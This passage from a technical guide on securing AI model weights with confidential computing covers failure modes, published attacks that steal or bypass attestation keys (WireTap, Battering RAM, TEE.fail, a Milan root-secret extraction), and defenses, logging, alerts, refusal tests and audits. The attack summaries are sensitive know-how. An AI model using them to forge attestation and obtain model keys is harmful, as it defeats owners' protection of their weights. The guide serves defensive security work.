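| Inference program crashes, persistence mode on | The program restarts, but the VM and GPU session survive | No, unless the program has to request the key again | A short outage while the model reloads |
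| GPU driver exits | The session keys are lost, and the GPU needs a reset | Yes, before the GPU becomes ready again | CUDA errors, and possibly a VM reboot |
| Someone switches off the ready state | The driver can't load | Yes, after the VM restarts | No working GPU until then |
| Guest reboots | Memory and the guest's key pair are lost | Yes | A full model load, and possibly an index 9 mismatch on Google Cloud |
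| VM stops and starts | As for a reboot, and the host may be different | Yes | A full load, or a refusal if the new host is out of date |
| Host maintenance on a GPU machine | The VM stops and may restart elsewhere | Yes | On Google Cloud, 10 or 60 minutes' notice |
| Live migration | Processor, patch level and certificates | No | A very short pause, then a new processor identity at the next check |
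| Kubernetes replaces a pod that has its own VM | The whole VM | Yes | A startup delay, or a running pod with "system not initialized" errors |
| Kubernetes replaces a pod in a shared VM | The pod's identity, but not the VM's measurements | Only if the broker checks each pod | No change in the VM's measurements |
| Autoscaler adds a server | There is another VM and another copy of the weights | Yes, for the new server | A burst of key requests |
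| Someone restores a disk snapshot | The disk returns to an earlier state | Yes | A refusal if the policy no longer accepts that image |
| Someone clones a VM from its disk | A second VM has the same measurements | Yes, for the clone | An extra lease request |
| Administrator changes a node's GPU mode | The GPU resets | Yes | Running workloads on the node fail |
| Multi-GPU server uses up its counter values | Transfers to the GPUs fail | Yes, after the VM relaunches | The application crashes |
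| NVIDIA's diagnostics disable a memory channel | The GPU's measurements | Yes, because the server has to reload the model | A mismatch on drivers before 550.127.05 |

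## When the evidence itself cannot be trusted

The speech company's checks on patches, moves and repairs all depend on a valid signature coming from the machine that will receive the model key. This can fail in two ways. An attacker who has stolen an attestation key, the private key a chip uses to sign its evidence, can sign a description of a machine that doesn't exist. An attacker can also forward genuine evidence from a different machine.

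Suppose a thief holds a key from a fully patched Intel processor. The platform operator can calculate the expected measurements from the guest image. A forged report can therefore contain `MRTD = a41f`, `RTMR2 = d4a9`, `debug = false`, the broker's nonce and the thief's own public key. The report passes every processor check in the company's policy, so the broker encrypts the model key for the thief. Checking every minute instead of every 15 doesn't help, because the thief can sign new evidence as often as the broker asks.

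### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Three physical attacks in 2025 showed that this kind of theft is cheap. All three require the attacker to install a device called an interposer at the server's memory.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server within 45 minutes, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the machine was in "fully trusted status" at the time. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needs only "limited physical access to a server's motherboard", according to a researcher quoted by KU Leuven. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affects systems with DDR4, an older type of memory.

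*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attacks to newer servers, which use DDR5 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attack takes three minutes and requires a compromised operating system kernel. The kernel requirement does not protect against a dishonest operator, who already controls the host's kernel.

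Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of an AMD EPYC Milan processor using software alone, without physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, both of which a platform operator has.

The vendors declined to mitigate any of these attacks on the evidence. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection it offers and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps that position for the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations either, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces none for attacks like Battering RAM.

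| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | Milan root secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC 7413 |
| Access | Physical | Physical | Physical, plus the host's kernel | Host administrator, including firmware |
| Equipment | Second-hand electronics | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | None beyond the server |
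| What the attacker obtained | An Intel attestation key | Read and write access to protected memory | An Intel attestation key, and on AMD the signing keys of a program inside a confidential VM | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |
| Effect on GPU attestation | None reported | None reported | A verifier accepted another computer's NVIDIA evidence | None reported |
| Vendor's reply | Out of scope, no CVE | Out of scope | Out of scope | No action necessary |

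On Intel, TEE.fail obtained a key that can sign evidence for machines that don't exist. On AMD's Zen 5, it only extracted keys from software running in the VM, which exposes that VM's secrets but doesn't let the attacker forge AMD's evidence.

### How a stolen processor key defeats the GPU check

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues ran workloads without any TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Their targets included a front end for a large language model. They did not extract a Blackwell GPU's signing key, which NVIDIA keeps hidden from software, firmware and the host.

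The processor's report usually includes a hash of the GPU's report to link the two. Someone with the processor's key can sign a report containing any hash, so the link can't be trusted once the key is compromised. The GPU's report still proves that a healthy GPU exists somewhere, but it doesn't show the model owner where the weights will go.

### Why a patch can retire a stolen key

Because a firmware update also changes the key that signs AMD's evidence, it can make a stolen key useless. The processor derives each version's key by hashing a secret repeatedly. For one layer of firmware, Shen and Qin's description simplifies to:

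`secret for version v = the starting secret, hashed (255 − v) times`

The secret for version 23 has gone through 232 hashes and the secret for version 24 through 231. Anyone with the secret for version 24 can calculate the one for version 23 by hashing once more, but going the other way is infeasible because it would mean reversing the hash. A thief who exploits a flaw in version 23 therefore can't sign as version 24, and the owner can shut the thief out by requiring version 24. Intel's certification key also depends on the patch level, which makes a TCB recovery effective even after a theft.

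Several serious flaws have led to a new required version, including the live-migration flaw that Swidowski and colleagues reported. Fabricked, a 2026 software attack, could forge AMD attestation reports with a 100 percent success rate, according to Tom's Hardware. Shen and Qin list it among the flaws for which AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers.

The physical attacks are different because the weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated no microcode update can change this circuit. A policy therefore has no safer version to require, and a server can be both `UpToDate` and vulnerable. Issuing new keys to every machine wouldn't help for long, since the same attack would extract the new ones.

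Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs had better encryption, but Intel gave it up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. On fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, an integrity mode for memory encryption gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't claim that it does so against WireTap or TEE.fail.

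### The Milan exception

Milan processors have versioned keys, but Shen and Qin's attack exposes the root secret from which those keys are derived. The attacker can then calculate the key for every firmware version, so requiring a newer version gives no protection if the chip is affected.

AMD replied that the attack depends on an earlier flaw, which it had already disclosed, and the researchers confirmed this. However, the earlier flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture, and an attacker can put vulnerable old firmware back on the machine. AMD had relied on the versioned keys to expose anyone who did so, but they no longer can now that the root secret has been stolen. Owners of valuable weights should refuse this processor generation unless they have strong reasons to trust the hosts' administrators.

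Vendors sometimes patch attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that AMD also considered outside its threat model. AMD released firmware fixes for several EPYC series in December 2025, and a bit in the platform information shows whether a machine has the fix. Owners can add that bit to their policy. For any new attack, the practical question is whether firmware can fix the weakness, and owners can't determine that from the vendor's statement about scope.

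### The dispute over physical access

The vendors can fairly say that they never promised full protection against physical attacks. Intel stated in 2021 that memory encryption on its servers offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical capabilities. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive physical attacks, such as reading memory modules offline, from active tampering with a running machine. Memory encryption addresses passive attacks, but the vendors exclude active tampering from the threats they cover. The technology still does what its makers say for a customer who mainly fears a cloud's remote administrators or malware on the host.

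Owners of valuable weights worry about a different adversary, a state intelligence service that may be able to recruit a technician or get someone into the building, and that can easily afford $1,000 of equipment. RAND's conditions for SL4 require the TEE itself to resist physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues add that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, although the vendors' designs rely on that operator for physical security.

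The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is easier to defend for the contents of a server's memory than for attestation. Securing the building can protect the memory of the servers inside it. But an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and present forged evidence to a broker on another continent. Guarding the model owner's machines doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never goes near them. Every remote verifier is therefore exposed unless it can tell which machines are well guarded.

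Intel partly accepts this. It advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says platform owners can show which platforms they control.

### Whether a guarded data center is enough

An attacker could run the company's approved image on a genuine, fully patched server in a private workshop and pass attestation without a stolen key. The broker would then release the model key to the server's TEE, and the attacker could use physical access to read the TEE's memory. Data-center security prevents this only if the broker rejects machines outside the data center.

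| Deployment | Who can touch the server | Does physical security close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud, and the broker accepts only its chips | The provider's staff | Mostly, but a bribed insider or a government with power over the provider remains a threat |
| Large cloud, and the broker accepts any genuine chip | The provider's staff, though the attacker can use a server elsewhere | It protects weights already in memory, but not the release of keys |
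| Rented space in a shared data center | The facility's staff, and perhaps other tenants | Only with locked cages, tamper protection and supervised repairs |
| Customer's premises | The customer | No, if the customer might want the weights |
| Small host or marketplace of strangers | The server's owner | No |

Rezabek and colleagues argue for trusting large providers on economic grounds, since a provider that attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for the company's decisions but weaker for a single employee, who might gain a great deal while the employer bore most of the loss. It is also weaker for a small host with little reputation to protect.

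Customer premises are the hardest case, because shipping encrypted models to customers is one of the main commercial uses of confidential computing. Attestation still stops a customer's ordinary administrators from copying the weights, which means that any theft has to be deliberate. But it can't be expected to stop a determined customer with an interposer. The model's owner could send a less valuable model, or insist on a locked, monitored cabinet that the customer can't open alone.

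### What each defense stops

| Defense | Stops | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking certificates | Further use of a key after someone has reported its theft | Thefts that nobody has noticed, and thefts from other chips |
| Accepting only known chips | Keys stolen from chips elsewhere, and genuine servers in unsafe places | Attacks on a listed chip |
| Evidence of location | A machine elsewhere that borrows a cloud machine's identity | A dishonest provider, and forged processor evidence |
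| Binding the guest's key to the evidence | Genuine evidence forwarded on behalf of another machine | Forged evidence, which can contain any public key |
| Independent verifiers | A mistaken or corrupt verifier | Forged evidence that every verifier accepts |
| Fewer copies in fewer buildings | Some of the opportunities for physical theft | A broker that releases the key to a forged machine |

Revoking a stolen key is necessary but slow. Somebody has to discover the theft and report it, the vendor has to update its revocation list, and every verifier has to fetch the update. A careful thief will use the key once, to obtain a valuable model, and never reveal the theft.

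### Lists of known chips

The most effective way to limit the damage from a stolen key is to keep an allow-list of chips. Intel and AMD evidence contains or comes with an identifier unique to the processor, and the vendor's certificates tie the signing key to that identifier. A thief can use a stolen key to forge measurements but can't use it to impersonate another chip, so the broker rejects the forged evidence if the key's chip isn't on the list.

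Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a prototype of this approach. The organization that manages a server checks the vendor's certificates, extracts the chip's identifier and signs a certificate containing it. A verifier first performs ordinary attestation, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the organization's certificate. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine. The organization can also revoke a server's certificate without waiting for the vendor when it sells the server or suspects an attack. The list should use chip identifiers rather than signing keys, because the keys change with patch levels and the list would go out of date at every update.

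Intel has its own version, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, announced a first tool for extracting the identifiers. Three details of the draft matter to anyone who relies on these statements:

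- The signer need not be the owner. A policy that checks only the owner's name would accept a statement signed by the wrong party, so it must also name the signers it trusts.
- The draft has no way to revoke a single statement directly. Intel's tool gives each one a default life of five years, which is far too long for a server that might be sold after three. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, perhaps renewed at each TCB recovery.
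- When a server changes hands, its operator can perform an SGX Factory Reset. This gives the platform a new identifier, so the old statements no longer match it.

A reset also makes sense when a server arrives. Sakurai points out that a reset can remove platform information that someone might later use to forge evidence.

AMD lets registered cloud providers sign evidence with a provider-specific key, the VLEK, so that the certificate shows which cloud the machine belongs to. Shen and Qin note that the VLEK reaches the processor through a channel secured by the chip's ordinary attestation key. The VLEK therefore depends on the security of that key and doesn't provide independent protection on Milan.

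The list is only as reliable as the physical security of the listed chips. It also has to be kept up to date, because a cloud VM may restart on a host that the owner has never seen. The speech company could rent a sole-tenant node and list its few processors, or have the provider sign a list for the whole region. The company can also record which GPUs are in which server. The broker could then reject a report that pairs a listed processor with another server's GPU, though the company would have to update the record after every repair.

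### Evidence of location

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance to show that a confidential VM is running in a particular provider's data center. It combines the processor's evidence with a signed report from a TPM whose certificate the provider issued. The two reports cover some of the same boot measurements, so the verifier can check that they agree. On rented bare-metal servers, the VM's evidence also includes a hash of the TPM's public key, which ties both reports to one machine even if the host's software is malicious. The researchers built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX.

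The protection is weaker on an ordinary cloud VM, where the provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the verifier depends on the provider's honesty. The design doesn't yet work on AMD SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime registers needed for the comparison.

Its security proof also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. It covers an attacker who mixes genuine reports from two machines, but not one who holds a stolen Intel key. Owners should therefore use location evidence in addition to a chip list. Sakurai further objects that a TPM adds vulnerabilities and delays, citing about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. The added vulnerabilities might matter, but the delay hardly does for a model that takes minutes to load.

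Another scheme, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared public registry of chips and their physical locations. Sakurai says joining takes a lot of effort, because members may have to inspect a machine in person and a majority must approve each entry. That effort makes sense for networks of strangers who have no provider in common. A company that rents from one cloud can use a simpler assurance, a list signed by that cloud.

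### Second opinions and fewer copies

Having two verifiers check the same evidence helps if one of them has a bug or a corrupt employee, but not if the signing key was stolen, because both will find the signature valid. To catch a forgery, the second check must depend on a different secret, held in a different device that is tied to the same machine. Apple's rule of rooting software attestation in at least two vendors follows this principle. TEE.fail showed that an ordinary pair of Intel and NVIDIA verdicts doesn't meet it.

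Limiting the number of copies is the only measure in the table that also reduces the risk from well-placed insiders. Suppose each building that holds the weights has a 1 percent chance of a successful physical theft in a year, independent of the others. The figure is invented, but it shows how the risk grows:

`chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.99^(number of buildings)`

With two buildings the chance is about 2 percent, and with 20 it is about 18 percent. Servers that share one guarded hall add less risk than the same number spread over many sites, because an intruder has to get past the same guards to reach any of them. An owner who needs many locations to serve customers quickly could keep the most valuable model in a few of them and run smaller models in the rest.

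## Logs, alerts and tests that show the checks are working

The speech company's safeguards can fail without any customer noticing. If the request router stops checking leases, customers still get their transcripts, even from a server that no longer passes attestation. The company will find out only through its records, its alerts, or tests designed to trigger a refusal.

### What to record for each check

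NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* sends every attestation and key-release event to a SIEM, the system in which a security team collects and searches its logs. Each event includes the VM's identity, image version, measurement ID, policy version, decisions, time, verifier identity and reason for any failure. To re-examine a decision later, the owner also needs the nonce, a hash of the evidence, the collateral version and the key's identifier. A refusal might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

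```
time         09:15:10 UTC
event        key request after restart
server       replica 17, processor 77ab, GPU c0d5
guest key    5e21             hash of the public key
workload     RTMR2 d4a9, container b6d3, weights e90b
nonce        94f0
evidence     hash 1d8c, raw copy in the evidence store
verifier     instance v2, token 8a63
policy       revision 8
collateral   edition 21, fetched 08:42, hash 6c0e
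verdict      refused
reason       VBIOS V11 not in {V12}
key          K-04, withheld
```

Intel's tokens include several of these fields, such as the token's identifier (`jti`). They also list each platform component's version in `sgx_tcb_comp_svn`, which can help explain an `OutOfDate` result.

The log must never contain weights, keys, prompts, responses or decrypted intermediate data, because it leaves the protected environment and the operator's staff may be able to search it. NVIDIA also excludes customer data and confidential model names, so the example identifies the model only by a hash.

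Secrets can still end up in the logs by accident. A guest can attach up to 1 MiB of its own data to an Intel attestation request, and if that data is JSON, it reappears in the token. Intel's SIEM integration then forwards the token to the log. If a developer added a customer's name to the data while debugging, the name would be logged as well. One way to catch such leaks is to send a test server a prompt containing a unique made-up phrase, then search every log for it.

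Under NVIDIA's division of duties, the model owner chooses which events the workload emits, but whether they are collected is up to the platform operator. Because the operator could discard the guest's records, the owner's broker should keep its own.

Intel's *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) integration* describes two problems with relying on its events. A "successful attestation" event shows that the machine matched the owner's policies only if the request set `policy_must_match` to true. The events are also about 12 KB each, but Splunk, a widely used SIEM, cuts off events at 10 KB by default, so the missing part may include the field an investigator needs.

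### Keeping the raw evidence

A log entry that records only "passed" is of little use when someone discloses a flaw six months later. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposed keeping the attestation evidence so that the owner can later check it against a stricter policy and find out when each machine was first and last exposed to the flaw. Version numbers in an ordinary log might also show this, but only if someone had recorded the right ones.

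To repeat the original decision, the owner also needs the policy, reference values, certificates and collateral that applied at the time. Red Hat requires that nobody, including the authors, alter an old policy. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) similarly calls for tamper-evident histories of policies, keys and attestation decisions. These histories should record who approved each policy change and which policy the verifier used for each decision.

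The hardware's signature shows whether evidence has been altered, but not whether any has been deleted. Keylime's evidence comes from a TPM, whose timer only moves forward, so an old report copied into a gap would be out of sequence. Intel TDX evidence has no such timer. The speech company should number its records and include a hash of the previous record in each one.

Someone who steals a signing key could also forge backdated evidence. An independent timestamp, added when evidence arrives, would show what existed before the theft. Keylime's verifier has settings for a timestamp service, a permanent evidence store and a public log that exposes later changes.

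The records are cheap to store. With 200 servers, a check every 15 minutes and 12 KB per event, the company would record about 230 MB a day, or 84 GB a year. Even if raw evidence tripled that, the total would be only about 250 GB a year. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that disclosing evidence and verdicts may help an attacker, for example by showing which servers run old firmware, so the company should restrict access to the archive.

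### Five measures and their alerts

The thresholds below assume the company's existing settings of a check every 15 minutes, a 20-minute lease and an hourly collateral refresh. A verdict is current if the server passed a check within the last 20 minutes.

| Measure | Alert rule | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serving replicas with a current verdict | Call someone if any replica serves without one for more than 2 minutes, the normal shutdown time | The router or guest isn't enforcing leases |
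| Age of the oldest verdict | Warn at 16 minutes | A replica missed a renewal because of a network fault, a slow verifier or a failed check |
| Age of the collateral | Warn at 2 hours, and call someone at 12 | The cache can't reach a vendor, or the vendor has retired an interface |
| Time left on leases | Call someone if more than 5 percent of replicas have less than 4 minutes left | A shared fault is about to stop the service |
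| Key releases without a matching deployment | Call someone at the first one | An unrecorded restart, a cloned VM or an attacker running an approved image |

The company should count serving replicas from the router's traffic, not from the broker's lease list. A replica without a lease wouldn't appear on that list, so the share would stay at 100 percent. The rule also has to count individual replicas, because one bad server among 200 leaves the share at 99.5 percent.

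Collateral needs a second alert, perhaps 30 days before it expires, because a cache can refresh every hour and still hold a certificate that expires tomorrow.

The company compares each key release with its deployment records by replica, image and time. Automatic restarts after host maintenance won't match a planned deployment, but each should follow the end of an old lease. The company needs to immediately investigate any release that increases the total number of leases without a planned deployment.

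AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* explains that when a decryption request includes a signed attestation document, the CloudTrail log records details from that document. In AWS's example for Nitro Enclaves, its own TEE, these details include the enclave's identifier and image digest. If only enclaves should use a key, a successful decryption without these fields means someone obtained access without attestation, perhaps by editing the key's policy. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) warns that this arrangement still has operational risks even when the cryptography is correct.

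Every alert should also fire when its data stops arriving, because a chart with no data can look much like one with no failures. Edgeless Systems' *Observability* describes two metrics in Contrast, the company's software for confidential containers. One counts attestation failures, and the other is a number identifying the current version of the approved manifest. An unexpected change in that number would show that someone had changed the policy. But Contrast's metrics are off by default.

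### One shared cause or one bad machine

If the company spreads its 200 servers' checks evenly, about 13 run every minute, so when the shared collateral expires, about 40 servers fail within three minutes, all for the same reason. A broken machine keeps failing while servers with the same image and policy pass.

| Cause | Which servers fail | How the failures develop |
|---|---|---|
| Expired collateral | All servers that depend on it | About 13 a minute, all within 15 minutes, with the same expiry error |
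| Verifier outage | All servers that use that verifier | Renewals time out, and leases end between 5 and 20 minutes after the outage begins |
| New patch level | Servers of the affected processor family without the patch | All within 15 minutes of the verifier loading the new data, with the status `OutOfDate` |
| Fault on one host | The VMs on that host | Several failures that share a processor identity |
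| Fault or tampering on one machine | One server | The same mismatch at every attempt |

A missing token can mean that the verifier is down or that it rejected the machine. Intel's service returns an error and no token if a machine fails the service's built-in policy, which requires the components that gather evidence to be up to date. The alert therefore has to distinguish a timeout from a rejection.

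Faults on a single AMD host can be confusing because its guests share one security processor. Google Cloud notes that the host can throttle a guest's access to the processor and that firmware updates can happen at any time. The quickest way to find the cause is usually to compare the failed server's record with that of a similar server that still passes.

The company should group alerts by reason, processor family, host and policy revision, so that an outage produces one call to the on-call engineer instead of 200. But grouping can hide a tampered server among the others, so once the company has fixed the shared cause, it should list every server that still fails and investigate each one separately.

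### NVIDIA's table of failure modes

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* sets out which component should report each fault in a deployment of confidential VMs, and what the operator should see:

| Failure | Component that should report it | What the operator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Missing launch setting | Launch software | A refusal that names the setting, image or device |
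| Evidence doesn't match | Guest's attestation client and verifier | A refusal with a reason code |
| GPU outside confidential mode | Drivers, GPU management tools or verifier | An error or refusal that names the GPU's mode |
| Missing or expired reference values, collateral or revocation data | Verifier and reference-value service | A failure that names the missing or expired item |
| Key service down, or policy denies the key | Key broker | An error with the key ID, policy version and requester's identity |
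| Blocked SSH, debugging or privileged access | Guest protections, launch policy or emergency-access procedure | A refusal that names the access path and the policy |

Each log entry or alert should identify a specific cause, because an engineer on duty who sees only "attestation failed" can't tell tampering from an expired certificate.

NVIDIA's equivalent for Kubernetes, *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, also covers faults such as a missing RuntimeClass, the setting that tells Kubernetes to run a pod in a confidential VM.

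### Four refusals to test

NVIDIA's acceptance tests deliberately create faults and check that the system withholds the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* calls for a sample key and model that contain nothing sensitive, along with the expected logs and errors. The company running the tests should start and finish each test session by loading the sample model on an approved server. Otherwise, a broken network could make every refusal test appear to pass by also blocking the key.

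The most important test starts a changed image. The tester adds an option to the kernel's command line and requests the sample key. The broker should refuse the request and report a mismatch in RTMR2. NVIDIA also recommends changing the virtual firmware, disk image and number of virtual processors. Each change needs its own run, because a refusal caused by one could hide a missing rule for another.

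For the GPU test, the operator turns off confidential mode on a spare machine. NVIDIA accepts a refusal at launch, during attestation or at key release, so the tester should record at which stage it happened. In the speech company's design, the measured guest checks the mode and stops, so the test shows that the guest's check works but not that the broker would catch the fault.

To check that expired collateral is rejected, the company gives a test verifier an expired copy and blocks it from downloading a new one. The verifier should reject the machine before the broker releases anything. This test can reveal that someone left on an emergency setting that accepts expired data, but only if the test verifier has the same configuration as the production one.

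The last test disables the sample key and restarts the server. Decryption should fail during startup. If the model loads anyway, the guest has probably kept a copy of the key on disk, and disabling the real key wouldn't stop a restarted server from loading the model either.

In each case, the company should keep the refusal record and confirm that the right alert reached the right person. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires testing both acceptance and refusal, and checking the audit events, after any update to the verifier or key service. Running these tests monthly would also catch unreported changes. NVIDIA's validation template adds measurements of how long attestation and key release take, which can reveal a slowdown before nonces start to expire.

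### Drills on a running model

NVIDIA's key-release tests mostly cover server startup and don't measure how long a running server keeps answering requests after it loses approval. The company can measure this with a test replica that runs the sample model.

A script sends the replica one numbered request every second, both through the router and directly. Just after the replica passes its 9:00 check, the company revokes the replica's approval. With the existing settings, the next check should fail at 9:15:10 and the replica should be down by 9:17:10. If answers through the router stop on time but direct answers continue, the router works but the guest isn't enforcing its lease. If both continue until 9:22, the system probably accepted a token after the revocation or wrongly applied a retry allowance to a rejection.

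The delay depends on when the company revokes approval. If it did so at 9:14, a healthy system would stop the replica in just over three minutes, which would be weak evidence of the longest possible delay.

Two other faults deserve a drill:

- Block the replica's connection to the verifier just after a successful check at 9:00. It should stop accepting requests when its lease ends at 9:20. Restoring and blocking the connection again, without letting a check finish, shouldn't give it more time.
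- Ask the operator to pause the VM for 30 minutes. When it resumes, it should renew its lease before it answers anything. If it answers first, its clock probably stopped during the pause.

The company should also rehearse emergency access, which NVIDIA calls "break-glass". The operator may relaunch or replace a VM to restore service, but this must not give anyone unencrypted keys. If any measured component differs in the replacement, the broker should withhold production keys until the owner has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

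### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor should choose a few releases at random from the key service's own log, because a list prepared by the company could leave some out. For each one, the company should be able to reconstruct the decision to release a key by producing the raw evidence, nonce, collateral, signed policy revision, verdict and matching deployment. The auditor can then check the evidence with a separate verifier.

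The auditor should also send a fresh nonce to several running replicas, because old records only show that a server passed in the past. A signed reply containing the nonce shows what the hardware reports today. As in the company's own checks, the reply must also contain the hash of the public key in that replica's lease.

Other useful records include the following:

- the policy history, with the people who approved each revision;
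- refusal tests from after the latest verifier or key-service update, with their raw logs;
- drill timings, including drills that failed and what the company changed afterward;
- any emergency shutdown of key release, with who ordered it, why, what it affected and how the company approves recovery.

Auditors should inspect production settings directly, because a single option can make many otherwise good records unreliable. For example, Keylime has a testing mode with looser checks, controlled by the variable `KEYLIME_TEST`, and an auditor should confirm that this mode is off.

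Auditors also need evidence that the verifier itself is working properly. Intel provides a tool that takes an attestation token, retrieves an audit report on the services that produced it, and independently checks those services' evidence. For controls that outsiders can't inspect, such as limits on what a cloud provider's staff can do, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a third-party review of AWS's Nitro System. Such a review is useful, but the auditor should check its date and which systems it covered.

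### Why a green dashboard proves little

Many dashboards display what the platform operator reports about its own machines, so relying on them still means trusting the operator. An operator that had tampered with a server could change the report or leave the server out.

Google Cloud's *Monitor Confidential VM integrity* describes a service that is on by default and records boot-integrity events in Google's logging system. The service can help detect an accidental change or an intruder in the guest. It gives much weaker evidence about tampering by Google itself, because Google manages the virtual TPM, the monitor and the logs.

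The service also compares each boot with an earlier baseline, so a legitimate kernel update can cause a failure. Google Cloud's *Automating responses to integrity validation failures* explains that the owner can then update the VM's baseline. If a script did this after every failure, it would add a tampered kernel to the baseline, and the dashboard would show later boots of that kernel as passing.

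An independent verifier's dashboard is better evidence but may be incomplete. Intel's *Reports and metrics* (2024) describes a request report that is limited to 1,000 entries and may omit some failed requests. With 200 servers checking every 15 minutes, 1,000 entries cover only 75 minutes. Intel updates its analytics page for partners once a day, which is too slow for an alert on a 20-minute lease.

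An auditor can judge any dashboard by asking whether a dishonest operator could run a modified server while every indicator stayed green. If so, the dashboard may still help engineers keep the service running, but the auditor needs signed evidence and the broker's records to confirm that the servers are in an approved state.

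## Responding when a running model loses valid attestation

When a running server fails an attestation check, the owner rarely knows why at first. The verifier may have had an outage, someone may have forgotten a policy update, or an intruder may be copying the weights. An intruder could keep copying while the owner investigates, so the owner should start with steps that make sense whatever the cause and are easy to reverse.

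The speech-recognition company's procedure starts when the verifier rejects a server's evidence or a lease runs out without a verdict:

1. Stop releasing keys to the affected machine or measurement.
2. Take the replica out of traffic.
3. Sort the cause into one of four classes.
4. Save the evidence that stopping the VM would destroy.
5. Stop the VM, reset the GPU, revoke the server's certificates and, if necessary, disable the model key.
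6. Work out whether anyone could have taken the weights and whether the law requires a report.
7. Return the server to service once it meets fixed conditions.

### Stopping keys and traffic

Stopping key releases comes first because each release creates another decrypted copy of the weights. The suspect replica already has a copy, but it may restart and request the key again, and an autoscaler may start more servers from the same image. Stopping releases also causes little disruption at first, because servers already running have the decrypted weights and keep working.

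The block should be as narrow as the facts allow:

| What to block | When | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, by its processor and GPU identifiers | A single replica fails | None for other servers |
| One measurement or patch level | Several servers with the same software or firmware fail | Other servers in that state can't restart |
| One model key | The key may have leaked | No server can load that model |
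| All key releases | Someone may have tampered with the broker or its policy | No server can load any model |

The runbook in NVIDIA's *Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers disabling key release in an emergency. The on-call engineer should be able to disable it without asking anyone, but re-enabling it should require two people.

Next, the broker cancels the replica's lease and the router stops sending it requests. The company can drain the replica, letting requests in progress finish, or cut it off at once. Draining avoids failed requests but leaves customers' audio on a machine that may be compromised. The company limits draining to two minutes and cuts off any server whose measurements have changed, unless the new values match a planned change.

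These two steps should be automatic, with one exception written into the rules beforehand. If Intel declares a new patch level, every server can fail for the same reason within 15 minutes, and removing them all would shut down the service. If only a server's patch status has changed, the company therefore lets it keep running for up to four hours while an engineer reads the advisory.

### Four classes of cause

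The company compares the rejected evidence with the last evidence that passed and with its own change records. The company chose the time limits below, which don't come from a standard.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Further service allowed | Who decides | Requests in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check not completed | Timeouts or verifier errors, usually on many servers at once | None after the lease ends | The engineer on call, who may switch to a backup verifier | Drain |
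| Expected change not yet approved | Each new value matches one the company calculated beforehand, and a change record names the server | Two minutes for draining | The two people who sign policy revisions | Drain |
| Known flaw not yet patched | The measurements are the same, but the patch status or advisory list has changed | Four hours, then any grace period the policy allows | The model owner's security lead, after consulting the data owner | Drain if the server has to stop |
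| Unexplained mismatch | Any other difference, including an invalid signature | None | The engineer on call may stop the server, but only the security lead and key custodian together may restore it | Cut off at once |

A mismatch is unexplained by default, and a server belongs in another class only if the evidence supports it. An operator's statement that "we updated the firmware last night" isn't enough, because a dishonest operator would say the same thing. A memory-repair advisory also doesn't explain a mismatch on a GPU that has no repair record. In NVIDIA's design for confidential VMs, the model provider controls the keys, so the operator can supply facts but shouldn't decide whether a mismatch on its own host is harmless.

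Two patterns are especially suspicious. If one replica times out while the other 199 reach the same verifier, the verifier is working, and someone may be blocking a check that the replica would fail. A VM's launch measurement (MRTD) can't change while it runs, so if a report shows a different MRTD and the VM hasn't restarted, the report came from another VM.

### Graded verdicts

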